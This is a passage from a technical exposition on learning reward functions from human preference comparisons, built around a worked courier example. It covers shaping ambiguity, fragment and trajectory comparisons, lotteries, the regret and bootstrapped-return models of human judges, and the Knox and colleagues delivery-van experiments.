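
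Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and to train the reward model to predict these amounts. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person, the amounts are utility differences in dollars, and enough of them determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum gathered judgements of this kind on more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than with ordinary comparisons. No money changed hands, so the amounts are only what annotators said they would pay.

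In the most direct of the three experiments, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for DPO on plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 per cent, which add up to more than 100 because either model counts as correct when the annotator is indifferent. So counting wins usually identifies the preferred model, but when the sizes of the differences favour the other model, annotators usually prefer that one. The same annotators supplied the amounts and the overall verdicts, so some of the agreement may reflect consistency in how each person answers.

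The second experiment used an existing reward model instead of people. DPO received only the sign of each reward difference, while the new method received the difference itself and achieved an average reward 50 per cent higher. The labels were noiseless, as in the theorem, so the result shows how much is lost by recording only the sign, but not how much is lost when labels are noisy and their frequencies carry some of the missing information.

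The third experiment trained a chatbot on the annotators' real judgements. Both methods favoured the better answer about equally often, in 51.6 per cent of held-out cases for the new method and 51.1 per cent for DPO. When cases were weighted by the amounts annotators had stated, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. DPO did better on differences of style, with 66.7 per cent against 55.6, as one would expect if the new method gives up small improvements to secure larger ones. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models with GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent.

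## Comparisons between trajectories

A vehicle has a single utility, but a reward function assigns a number to each step of a trip. To learn about these step rewards, an observer can show the courier two trips and ask which is better. We assume for now that the answers follow the logit model, with the trips' returns in place of the utilities. A trip's return is the discounted sum of its step rewards. If the observer knows the inverse temperature $\beta$, they can calculate the difference between the two returns from how often the courier gives each answer. Each comparison therefore gives one linear equation in the step rewards.

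The courier has four unknown rewards and three full trajectories, with returns of 2, 2.7 and 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, the courier prefers the careful trip by the shop to the direct trip 67 times in 100, and to the careless trip 86 times in 100. These frequencies give

$$r_{\text{shop}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{careful}} - r_{\text{direct}} = 0.7, \qquad 0.9\,r_{\text{careful}} - 0.9\,r_{\text{careless}} = 1.8.$$

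Comparing the direct trip with the careless one adds nothing, because that difference follows from the other two. Two equations for four unknowns leave two free numbers, $k$ and $m$:

$$r_{\text{direct}} = 2-k, \quad r_{\text{shop}} = 0.9m-k, \quad r_{\text{careful}} = 3-m, \quad r_{\text{careless}} = 1-m.$$

These are the courier's original rewards after potential shaping with $\Phi(\text{start}) = k$ and $\Phi(\text{shop}) = m$. Setting $k = 0$ and $m = 3$ gives the shaped rewards from the earlier table, 2, 2.7, 0 and −2.

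Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function in any environment. They call a step impossible if it has probability zero, and unreachable if no possible trajectory from a start state includes it. For example, a step along a road on an island the courier can't get to is possible but unreachable. In the table, full trajectories begin at a start state, and $\beta$ is known wherever the comparisons are noisy.

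| Unlimited data | What remains free | Free numbers for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | 0 |
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at start states; rewards of unreachable steps | 1 |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at all start states; rewards of unreachable steps | 2 |
| Choices between lotteries over full trajectories | As in the row above, and a positive factor | 3 |
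| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least as much as in the row above, and more in some environments | 4, within limits |

### Fragments

Fragments reveal the most because a single step is itself a fragment. So is the empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. If the courier prefers a step to the empty fragment with probability $P$, the reward of that step is

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

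An observer who repeats this for every possible step learns the whole reward function, including the rewards for the roads on the island. If the observer doesn't know $\beta$, they can learn the reward function only up to a positive factor, as with single options.

A person may find it hard to compare a step with nothing, but the observer can manage without the empty fragment. Suppose the courier compares "carefully home from the shop", by itself, with "directly home". Under the original rewards, the two are worth 3 and 2, and the courier prefers the careful road 73 times in 100. Under the shaped rewards, they are worth 0 and 2, and the courier prefers the careful road 12 times in 100. This comparison therefore distinguishes the two reward functions, even though they produce identical preferences between full trajectories.

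In the equations above, the new answer implies $m = k$, which leaves one free number. Comparing the step to the shop, by itself, with "directly home" determines that number. The true difference is −2 and the equations give $0.9k - 2$, so $k = 0$, and the four comparisons together determine the four rewards.

The last question is hard for the courier, who has to judge the step to the shop as worth 0 and ignore the good road it leads to. If people take that road into account, the theorem about fragments doesn't apply to their answers.

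### A constant added to every step

The lengths of the fragments matter. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step changes the return of an $n$-step fragment by

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}),$$

which is the same for all fragments of that length. An observer who compares only fragments with equal numbers of steps therefore can't detect the constant, even with unlimited data.

For the courier, subtracting 1 from every step leaves the gaps between the single-step rewards unchanged, and the two trips by the shop still differ by 1.8. But the direct trip now scores higher than the careful one, 1 to 0.8. Adding any constant below about −0.78 has the same effect. The observer would then have a reward function that fits every comparison but ranks the wrong trip highest.

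This is a practical risk when researchers cut video clips to a standard length before showing them to people. The unknown constant does no harm in an environment that never ends, where adding a constant is a special case of shaping. Where the agent can end the task, the constant determines how strongly the agent favors ending it. One comparison between trips of different lengths is enough to determine the constant, since the gap between the careful and the direct trip is $0.7 + 0.9c$. Padding the shorter clip with time spent at home also works, as long as the observer keeps the reward for staying at home fixed at 0.

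Skalse and colleagues assume that people compare fragments of every length, and they leave the effect of a minimum or maximum length to future work.

### Full trajectories

With full trajectories, the ambiguity in the courier's rewards was potential shaping. To see why this holds in general, suppose two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ produce the same noisy comparisons. Then they agree on every difference between returns, so there is a constant $k$ with $G - G' = k$ for every full trajectory.

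Take any reachable state $s$. Some fragment $\zeta$ of $n$ steps leads there from a start state, and some trajectory $\xi$ continues from there. The return of the whole is $G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi)$, and the same holds for $G'$. Since the two totals differ by $k$,

$$G(\xi) - G'(\xi) = \frac{k - G(\zeta) + G'(\zeta)}{\gamma^n}.$$

The right side doesn't contain $\xi$, so the gap is the same for every way of continuing from $s$. The left side doesn't contain $\zeta$, so it is also the same for every route to $s$. It depends on the state alone, and we can call it $\Phi(s)$. Now split $\xi$ into its first step, from $s$ to $s'$, and the rest. Each return is the reward of that step plus $\gamma$ times the return of the rest, and subtracting one from the other gives

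$$\Phi(s) = R(s,a,s') - R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s'),$$

which is potential shaping with the terms rearranged. At a start state the route $\zeta$ is empty, so $\Phi = k$. At a terminal state both returns are 0, so $\Phi = 0$. In the other direction, shaping of this kind lowers every full trajectory's return by $k$ and so changes no comparison.

An observer who knew the exact return of every trip would know that $k = 0$, so numerical scores for whole trips add only the value of $k$ to what noisy comparisons provide.

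The proof also shows that comparisons leave one number in the potential free for each reachable state that isn't terminal, except that all start states share one. If a town has one start, 100 places that the courier can leave and 300 possible steps between them, then unlimited comparisons of full trips leave 100 numbers free and determine the other 200. The 100 free numbers aren't needed to find the best policy in the same town, because shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

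The observer doesn't need to compare every pair of trips. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a fitted reward function reproduces the true choice probabilities on some set of pairs, its returns differ from the true ones by the same constant for all trips linked by a chain of those pairs. In the drawing from the previous section, the trips are the dots and the compared pairs are the lines.

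The chain has to link trips from different start states, or the potential can differ between those states. Suppose the courier begins some mornings at the shop. "Carefully home from the shop" is then a full trajectory, and comparing it with "directly home" gives $m = k$, as before. If an observer only compares trips that begin in the same place, each start state keeps its own free constant, as each prompt did for language models. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) makes a similar point about averages over many trajectories. Shaping preserves the order of two distributions over trajectories when they share their start states. Otherwise, some potential function reverses the order.

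### Lotteries

An observer can also measure gaps between returns without any noise in the answers, by offering lotteries. The courier chooses between the direct trip for certain and a lottery that gives the careful trip with probability $p$ and the careless trip otherwise. A courier who ranks lotteries by their expected return prefers the lottery when

$$2.7p + 0.9(1-p) > 2,$$

that is, when $p$ is above about 0.61. By varying $p$ until the courier switches, the observer learns that the direct trip lies 61 per cent of the way from the careless trip to the careful one.

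Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices between lotteries determine a utility function up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. Skalse and colleagues apply this to returns. Adding a constant to all returns corresponds to shaping with the same $\Phi$ at all start states, and multiplying all returns by a factor corresponds to multiplying the rewards by that factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove the same correspondence within a broader framework in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

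Lotteries are one row below noisy comparisons in the table only because the observer is assumed to know $\beta$. If $\beta$ is unknown, noisy comparisons of full trajectories also leave the positive factor undetermined, so the two kinds of data are equally informative.

### Noiseless comparisons

Suppose the courier always names the trip with the higher return and reports ties. For this case, Skalse and colleagues give only bounds on how much about the reward function remains undetermined. Comparisons between fragments leave the reward function undetermined by at least a positive scale factor, and at most by any transformation of the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps 0 at 0.

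Each bound is tight in some environments. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent can always choose between a step worth 1 and a step worth 1.9, then two steps worth 1 return 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as one step worth 1.9. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, so only a common positive factor is free. If an agent instead receives one positive reward and then 0 forever, every positive value of that reward produces the same order of trajectories.

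The courier is between these extremes. The step to the shop ties with doing nothing, so its reward must be 0. The other fragments require

$$0.9\,r_{\text{careful}} > r_{\text{direct}} > r_{\text{careless}} > 0.$$

Careful, direct and careless rewards of 3, 2 and 1 satisfy this, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Rewards of 3, 2.9 and 1 are in the same order but don't satisfy it, because the careful trip by the shop would return less than the direct one. Yu (2026) notes in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* that a transformation can preserve the order of the step rewards without preserving the order of their sums.

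For full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove only that noiseless comparisons leave at least as much ambiguity about the reward function as lotteries do, and they note that in some environments noiseless comparisons leave more. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a later theorem about every conceivable infinite sequence of states and actions, including sequences that the environment rules out. If two reward functions rank all of these sequences the same way and $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, then the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus a constant. Noiseless comparisons of all these sequences would then be as informative as lotteries.

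Comparisons between trajectories can reveal the gaps between rewards, which the order of three vehicles cannot, because trajectories also differ in when each step occurs. Suppose that an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ can arrange steps worth 3, 2 and 1 in any sequence. Taking the middle step forever returns 20. A sequence of the other two returns between 10 and 30, depending on when the better step occurs. When $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, some sequence achieves each value in the range exactly, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. A sequence ties with 20 when the better step has half of the total discounted weight. If the middle step were worth 2.5, the tie would come at three quarters. This share shows where the middle reward lies between the other two, as the probability $p$ did in the lotteries.

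Skalse and Abate say it is unclear whether $\gamma$ has to be at least 0.5. Some lower limit is necessary, because the theorem fails at $\gamma = 0.1$. If each step has a reward of 3, 2 or 1, the steps after the first difference between two sequences can then offset that difference by at most 0.22, so the sequence with the higher reward at the first difference is always better. Changing the rewards to 3, 2.1 and 1 therefore leaves the ranking of all sequences unchanged. A lower limit is a minor restriction, because few applications discount so steeply.

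The inclusion of impossible sequences matters more, because the conclusion can fail completely if people compare only the trajectories that can occur. Skalse and Abate's counterexample is an environment shaped like a tree, in which the branches never rejoin before the end. Changing the rewards there can produce any increasing transformation of the returns, which leaves their order the same. The courier's town has this shape, except that the routes end at the same home. Raising the reward of the careful road from 3 to 100 changes the three returns from 2.7, 2 and 0.9 to 90, 2 and 0.9, in the same order.

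Skalse and Abate consider the full set of sequences more relevant, because a reward function that exploits the layout of one environment requires detailed knowledge of that environment and would produce different behaviour elsewhere. This is a good argument for someone designing a reward function, but an observer usually has only trips that someone could make, and for these the exact answer depends on the environment. Skalse and Abate leave a general treatment of restricted sets to further work.

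Asking about trips that nobody has made is one way to get closer to the full set. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses imagined trajectories and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. It restricts the pairs to those that differ in at most two features, so each answer concerns the trade-off between those two. When the answers are noiseless, a linear program finds weights that agree with all of them, and the method rescales the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1, which removes the free scale factor. If several sets of weights with different proportions agree with the answers, the program still returns only one of them.

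The theorem about all sequences also shows a limit of the lottery result, which assumes that people care only about the expected return. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. In a single choice, an observer could explain this by giving the larger prize a value below 10, but this explanation fails over many steps. A risk-averse person ranks lotteries by the expected value of a curved function of the return. If another reward function had a return equal to that curved function, it would rank all sequences as the original does. By the theorem, the two returns could then differ only by a factor and a constant, so the function couldn't be curved. Intuitively, a risk-averse person may accept or refuse the same gamble depending on what they have already earned, but a reward function gives a step the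 same number whatever came before it.

### Why order is not enough under chance

If nothing in the town happens by chance, the courier can choose the best trip from a ranking of the full trips. With chance, the courier can only choose between policies that lead to various trips with various probabilities, so it also matters how much better one trip is than another.

Suppose the courier stands at a fork with two ways home. One is worth 1 for certain. The other crosses a bridge that is open half the time, and is worth 3 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed. The bridge is worth 1.5 on average, so the courier should try it. If the open bridge were worth 1.2, the average would be 0.6 and the courier should take the certain road. Both reward functions rank the open bridge first, the certain road second and the closed bridge last. An observer can't distinguish them using noiseless comparisons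 of outcomes, and so can't learn from those comparisons which policy is optimal.

Methods that learn from order alone make mistakes of this kind. Yu studies a training method that uses no numerical rewards and scores each action by how often its results beat those of other attempts. In environments without chance, the optimal policy is stable under this method, meaning that training undoes small departures from it. But when the choice is between a certain 0 and an action that yields 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, the method moves towards the second action, which wins 90 per cent of comparisons but averages −1.1. Numerical rewards don't always prevent this mistake. In Yu's tests, a version of GRPO, a common method for training language models, also chose the worse action in all 20 runs, because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation.

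Noisy comparisons do distinguish the two bridges. With $\beta = 1$, the courier prefers an open bridge worth 3 to the certain road 88% of the time, but an open bridge worth 1.2 only 55% of the time. These frequencies show both the order of the options and the gaps between their values, so noisy data can reveal more about a reward function than noiseless data.

The noise helps only because it depends on the size of the gap. If the courier answered wrongly a quarter of the time, whatever the gap, every frequency would be 75 or 25 per cent, and we could infer only the order from them. The two kinds of noise also affect training differently. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the performance of Yu's method collapsed when errors were equally likely for all pairs, but dropped only slightly when they were concentrated on near-ties.

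Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on repeating each comparison often enough to learn its frequency. A model can reduce the need for repetition by pooling comparisons of different trajectories that share steps. Knowing $\beta$ is harder, because researchers can set the amount of noise in simulations but not for human annotators. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, for example, sets it in simulation by scaling the true reward until the average preference probability is 0.9.

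### Whole answers and single tokens

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat each token as a step, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The answer ends with a special token that leads to a terminal state. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is the sum of the token rewards. They prove that two token reward functions that differ by $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ imply the same preferences between complete answers to the same prompt.

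This leaves a lot of freedom, because text forms a tree. Each state contains every earlier token, so only one route leads to it. If two reward functions give every complete answer the same total, some potential always turns the first function into the second. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. One reward function gives −2 to the token "Sydney" at the start of an answer. Another gives −2 to the final token of every answer that starts with "Sydney". Both produce the same totals, so comparisons of whole answers can't show which token should receive the penalty.

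Comparing whole conversations reduces the earlier ambiguity from the free constant for each prompt. The user's next message is now an intermediate state, like the courier's shop. The observer can raise the rewards after that message only by lowering the reward of the step that leads to it.

Developers can use the freedom to distribute reward within an answer, since feedback on every token can make training easier than a single score at the end. *RED* (2024) spreads the score of a whole answer over its tokens. The token rewards add up to the original score plus an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the optimal policy is unchanged.

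DPO also implies a score for each token. Let $\lambda$ again be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $V(s)$ the value of the text so far when the model continues optimally under that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal model satisfies

$$\lambda \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The right side is the token's reward after shaping with $\Phi = V$. It is the same for all reward functions that the comparisons can't distinguish, because shaping a reward with a potential lowers $V$ by that potential, and the two changes cancel. Unlimited comparisons therefore identify this score, for a given reference model and penalty, but not the token's reward. The score measures how much the token improves or worsens the prospects of the whole answer.

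Rafailov and colleagues examined these scores in a model they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. The scores changed mainly at the tokens with the errors. They take a few examples like this one as an early sign that DPO can learn which parts of an answer deserve credit or blame. This is evidence that the model can detect where an answer goes wrong, but not that the underlying reward function penalises those tokens, because a reward function that imposed the whole penalty at the end of the summary would lead to the same scores.

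## What people judge when they compare trajectories

The results about fragments so far assume that the person comparing two fragments, the judge, scores each by the rewards inside it. But a judge who knows the courier's town may well prefer the step to the shop over going directly home, because the shop is on the best route. An observer who assumes the judge scored only the rewards inside the two fragments will conclude that the step itself is worth more than going home. What comparisons reveal about a reward function therefore depends on what the judge is scoring.

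### Three scores

Most work assumes that the judge scores partial return, which is the return of the fragment by itself:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a fragment fall short of the best ones. With $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the values under an optimal policy,

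$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\bigl[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr].$$

Regret is 0 when every action in the fragment is optimal and positive otherwise, and the judge prefers the fragment with less of it.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose bootstrapped return, which adds what the judge expects to happen after the fragment ends:

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma^n V(s_n).$$

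Here $V$ is the judge's own expectation, which may be wrong. The courier example discounts future rewards, although Marklund and Van Roy don't. The table scores the courier's four steps for a judge who knows the town and expects the courier to take the careful road from the shop.

| Fragment | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to shop | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Start to home | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
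| Shop to home, carefully | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shop to home, carelessly | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first two rows, a judge who scores partial return prefers going home, by 2 to 0. A judge who scores regret prefers the step to the shop, which has a regret of 0 against 0.7 for going home. A judge who scores bootstrapped return also prefers the step to the shop, by 2.7 to 2. The regret and bootstrapped-return judges see the same gap of 0.7 because both fragments start in the same place and, when nothing is random and the judge's expectations are right, regret is $V^*(s_0)$ minus the bootstrapped return. These two judges disagree when the starting points differ. For example, with logit noise and $\beta = 1$, the regret judge prefers the careful road from the shop over the step to the shop 50 times in 100, and the bootstrapped-return judge 57 times. The partial-return judge does so 95 times.

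Suppose the observer sees only the answers, and the judge prefers the step to the shop over going home 67 times in 100. If the judge scores partial return, the step's reward is 0.7 higher than that of going home. If the judge scores either of the other two, the answers fit the courier's true rewards of 0 and 2.

### What equal-length comparisons identify

Knox and colleagues ask whether unlimited comparisons lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They let the judge compare all pairs of fragments of some fixed length and treat the discount rate as unknown. They prove that regret comparisons always lead to such a reward function. Fragments with zero regret rank highest, and these are exactly the fragments that contain only optimal actions. Two reward functions that produce the same comparisons must therefore have the same top-ranked fragments, and so the same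 optimal actions in every state. The proof uses only the ranking, so it holds with or without noise.

The optimal policies don't determine the whole reward function. Potential shaping lowers $V^*$ and $Q^*$ in a state by the same amount, so it leaves every regret unchanged, and no comparison by regret can detect it. Comparisons without noise leave even more of the reward function undetermined. If the reward for going directly home were 0.8 instead of 2, the regret of that step would be 1.9 instead of 0.7. That is still below the regret of 2 for carelessness, so the judge would rank the four steps as before. The difference would matter if the careful road closed, as with the two couriers in the first section.

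For partial return, Knox and colleagues describe three situations in which comparisons fail to identify the optimal policies.

The first is noiseless comparison. One of their examples involves chance and works like the bridge in the previous section. Another involves no chance and requires only that fragments have a fixed length. Suppose the courier receives a reward of −10 for going directly home and −1 for each step by way of the shop. The trip by the shop then has a return of −1.9 and is clearly better. If the reward for each of its steps were −6, its return would be −11.4 and the courier should go directly home. A judge who compares single steps by partial return prefers any step by the shop to the direct road in both cases.

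The second is a task in which trajectories can have different lengths, so adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. Equal-length comparisons are unaffected by this constant, but comparisons by regret can change. If we subtract 1 from each of the courier's rewards, going home has regret 0 and the step to the shop has regret 0.2, so the judge's preference between them reverses.

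The third case involves one-step fragments when the discount rate $\gamma$ is unknown. A courier with $\gamma = 0.9$ should visit the shop, and one with $\gamma = 0.6$ should go home, since 0.6 × 3 is only 1.8. Comparisons of single steps by partial return are identical for both couriers, because the partial return of a single step doesn't contain $\gamma$.

The theorem that noisy comparisons of fragments determine every reward assumes noise of a known form, a known discount rate, and fragments of unequal length, including the empty one. Each of the three failures drops one of these assumptions, so none contradicts the theorem. If all three assumptions hold and the judge scores partial return, the observer learns more about the reward than they could from judgments based on regret, because shaping changes partial return but not regret.

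Padding shorter fragments with time after the episode ends, and fixing the reward for that time at 0, makes it possible to identify the constant. Knox and colleagues point out that this assumes judges also give that time zero value, which may be false if finishing early frees the courier for other work.

### How people compared delivery routes

Knox and colleagues tested which score people use by recruiting participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and teaching them to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin added 1 and a roadblock took away 1. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and both ended the trip. The researchers explained these amounts in dollars and let participants practise. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step fragments. For each pair,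 they could prefer one fragment, call the two the same, or say that they couldn't tell.

The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor answers to questions about the task, and 35 more who at least once preferred hitting a sheep. The other 50 gave 1,812 usable comparisons of 1,245 different pairs. Since the researchers had taught participants the rewards, they could compute every score and check how well it predicted the answers. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a participant's answer, on data not used to fit the model. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability.

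| Model of the judge | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted sum of partial return, end value and start value | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts individual answers well. The researchers chose many pairs on which the two scores disagree, so regret's advantage would probably be smaller on random pairs.

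The weighted sum in the last row is more informative. It combines the partial return, the optimal value of the fragment's end state, and the optimal value of its start state. The weights would be 1, 0 and 0 for partial return; 1, 1 and 0 for bootstrapped return; and 1, 1 and −1 for regret. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were 1, 0.94 and −0.53. Participants gave the end state's value almost as much weight as the rewards within the fragment, and subtracted about half as much of the start state's value as regret requires. This puts them roughly midway between regret and bootstrapped return, and far from partial return.

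Knox and colleagues then fitted reward functions to the answers and scored the resulting policies under the true rewards, with 0 for random driving and 1 for optimal driving. With about 180 comparisons or more, the policies from both models always scored above 0.9, and those from the regret model nearly always scored higher. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model's policies scored above 0.9 more often.

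Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. On the first 1,437 comparisons it scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. The two fragments in each of those pairs had the same number of moves before the end of the trip, so the comparisons gave no information about the penalty for a move. The researchers then added pairs in which one fragment ended earlier than the other. When they removed only these pairs from the full data set, the score fell back to −12.7. The undetected constant is therefore a problem in practice, even when human judges understand the task.

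Regret also did better in simulations where each model learned from judges who followed that model exactly. With 3,000 comparisons in each of 100 random grids, both models found near-optimal policies in 88 grids, regret alone did so in 8, and partial return alone in 3. So regret's advantage doesn't come only from describing people better.

The participants knew the rewards and could see the whole map, and nothing in the task was random. The study therefore can't show whether people prefer a good decision with a bad outcome to a bad decision with a good one, as they would if they judged by regret. People who know less about a task may also be unable to tell which actions are optimal.

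### Teaching people what to score

Researchers can also try to change which score people use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with the same kind of delivery task. In one experiment they displayed each fragment's partial return or regret next to it, which is possible only when the researchers already know the rewards. In other experiments they trained participants to calculate one of the two scores, or changed only the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to elicit partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to elicit regret. The table shows how often participants chose the fragment that the intended score favours, without and with the intervention.

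| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people agreed more with regret than with partial return in all four experiments. This supports the earlier study, but left less room for the interventions to increase agreement with regret. Training in regret didn't carry over to a new task with a spaceship, and participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return. They nevertheless said they agreed more often with the rule they had learned, with average ratings in the original task of 6.3 out of 7 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. The experiments with training and questions had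 only 9 or 10 participants per group, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

After participants were trained in partial return, their answers matched that model much more closely, but the reward functions fitted to those answers produced good policies less often than those fitted to untrained participants' answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems of partial return. If comparisons between trajectories of equal length contain no information about the penalty for a move, the penalty can't be recovered from them even when a judge follows the model perfectly.

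Another experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers distinguished regret from the change in expected return, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the prospects at the start. A question meant to get people to judge by the change in expected return moved them significantly towards regret instead. Wording can influence what people judge, but researchers can't yet reliably control the effect.

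The two kinds of answer can also complement each other. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, judgements by partial return show that winning is better than losing, while judgements by regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge by something close to regret, it is puzzling that methods which assume partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. A method that assumes partial return looks for a number for each step such that the sums explain the answers. If the judge scores regret, the numbers that fit are the optimal advantages,

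$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

which are the regrets of single steps with a minus sign. For the courier they are 0 for the step to the shop, −0.7 for going directly home, 0 for the careful road and −2 for the careless one.

Advantages still lead to the right policy when they are used as rewards. The best action in each state has advantage 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so for any discount rate a trajectory can return at most 0, and only if every action in it is optimal. In the courier's town, the advantages are the true rewards after potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$. Ng and colleagues identified this potential in 1999 as one that makes learning particularly easy. In simulations on 100 grids, a standard learning program learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards.

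Comparisons of equal length again leave a constant undetermined, so the fitted numbers could all be too low by 1. The trip by the shop would then return −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 and the direct road −1.7, and the courier would wrongly go home. Without discounting, an error in the constant can also keep an agent from ever finishing, because if some loop through the environment has a positive total, going around it forever is optimal. Knox and colleagues compared using the fitted numbers as rewards with taking the action that has the highest number in each state, which adding a constant doesn't affect. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. The sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the true optimal policy ends the task, correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75. Including time after the end of the task in the fragments brought the highest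 number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

The same reasoning gives a new interpretation of how developers train chatbots. They usually fit a score to comparisons of single answers, then train the model to maximise the score of each answer as if the conversation ended there. Ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify if annotators judge only the reward within an answer. But if they judge by regret, the score is an advantage, and the answer with the highest advantage is also best for the whole conversation. This would explain why the method works, but only if annotators can foresee how a conversation should continue. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a task with vans on a grid, where foresight is much easier.

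### What the judge believes

Regret depends on what the best continuation is, and judges can be wrong about that. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that the careful road has closed. This judge values being at the shop at 1, so the step to the shop is worth 0.9, while going directly home is worth 2. The judge prefers going home 75 times in 100. An observer who knows that the road is open, and assumes that the judge knows it too, will see an apparent regret of 1.1 for the step to the shop. If the observer already has the other three rewards right, the only way to explain this regret is to give the step a reward of −1.8. A program that uses this reward will go directly home, although the trip by the shop is better.

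Marklund and Van Roy object to regret because it recovers the judge's goal only if the judge's beliefs about the environment are correct. They add that people often want help from AI systems when they can't work out the best decisions themselves.

With bootstrapped return, the observer estimates the reward function $R$ and the judge's expectations $V$ together. The judge expects no further reward once the courier is home, so comparisons among fragments that end at home depend only on rewards. If they include the empty fragment at home, they determine all four of the courier's rewards. The comparison between the step to the shop and the direct road then reveals the judge's mistaken belief that being at the shop is worth 1.

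These fragments start in different states, and this matters. If they all started in the same state $s_0$, the observer could shape the reward with any potential $\Phi$ and subtract $\Phi$ from the judge's expectations, and every score would change by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

Marklund and Van Roy assume two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the judge's preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories. The second is that the judge compares fragments by imagining how each would continue under some policy and some transition probabilities, which may be wrong. Each fragment then gives a lottery that begins with the fragment and continues as imagined, and under this axiom the judge prefers one fragment to another exactly when they would prefer its lottery. Marklund and Van Roy prove that some pair of $R$ and $V$ then explains all comparisons between fragments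 through bootstrapped return. In every such pair, $R$ also represents the judge's preferences between lotteries, whatever the judge believes about how fragments continue.

The proof first subtracts from each reward the average reward per step in the imagined future, so that the expected sum of what remains is finite. This sum is $V$. The judge's beliefs affect $R$ only through the average, which is the same constant for every step and is harmless when trajectories never end. The proof then shows that $R$ is unique up to a positive factor and a constant by comparing fragments that end in the same state, so that $V$ cancels. It uses long fragments that mix the best and worst steps in various proportions. These mixtures replace lotteries, so the result does not require noise.

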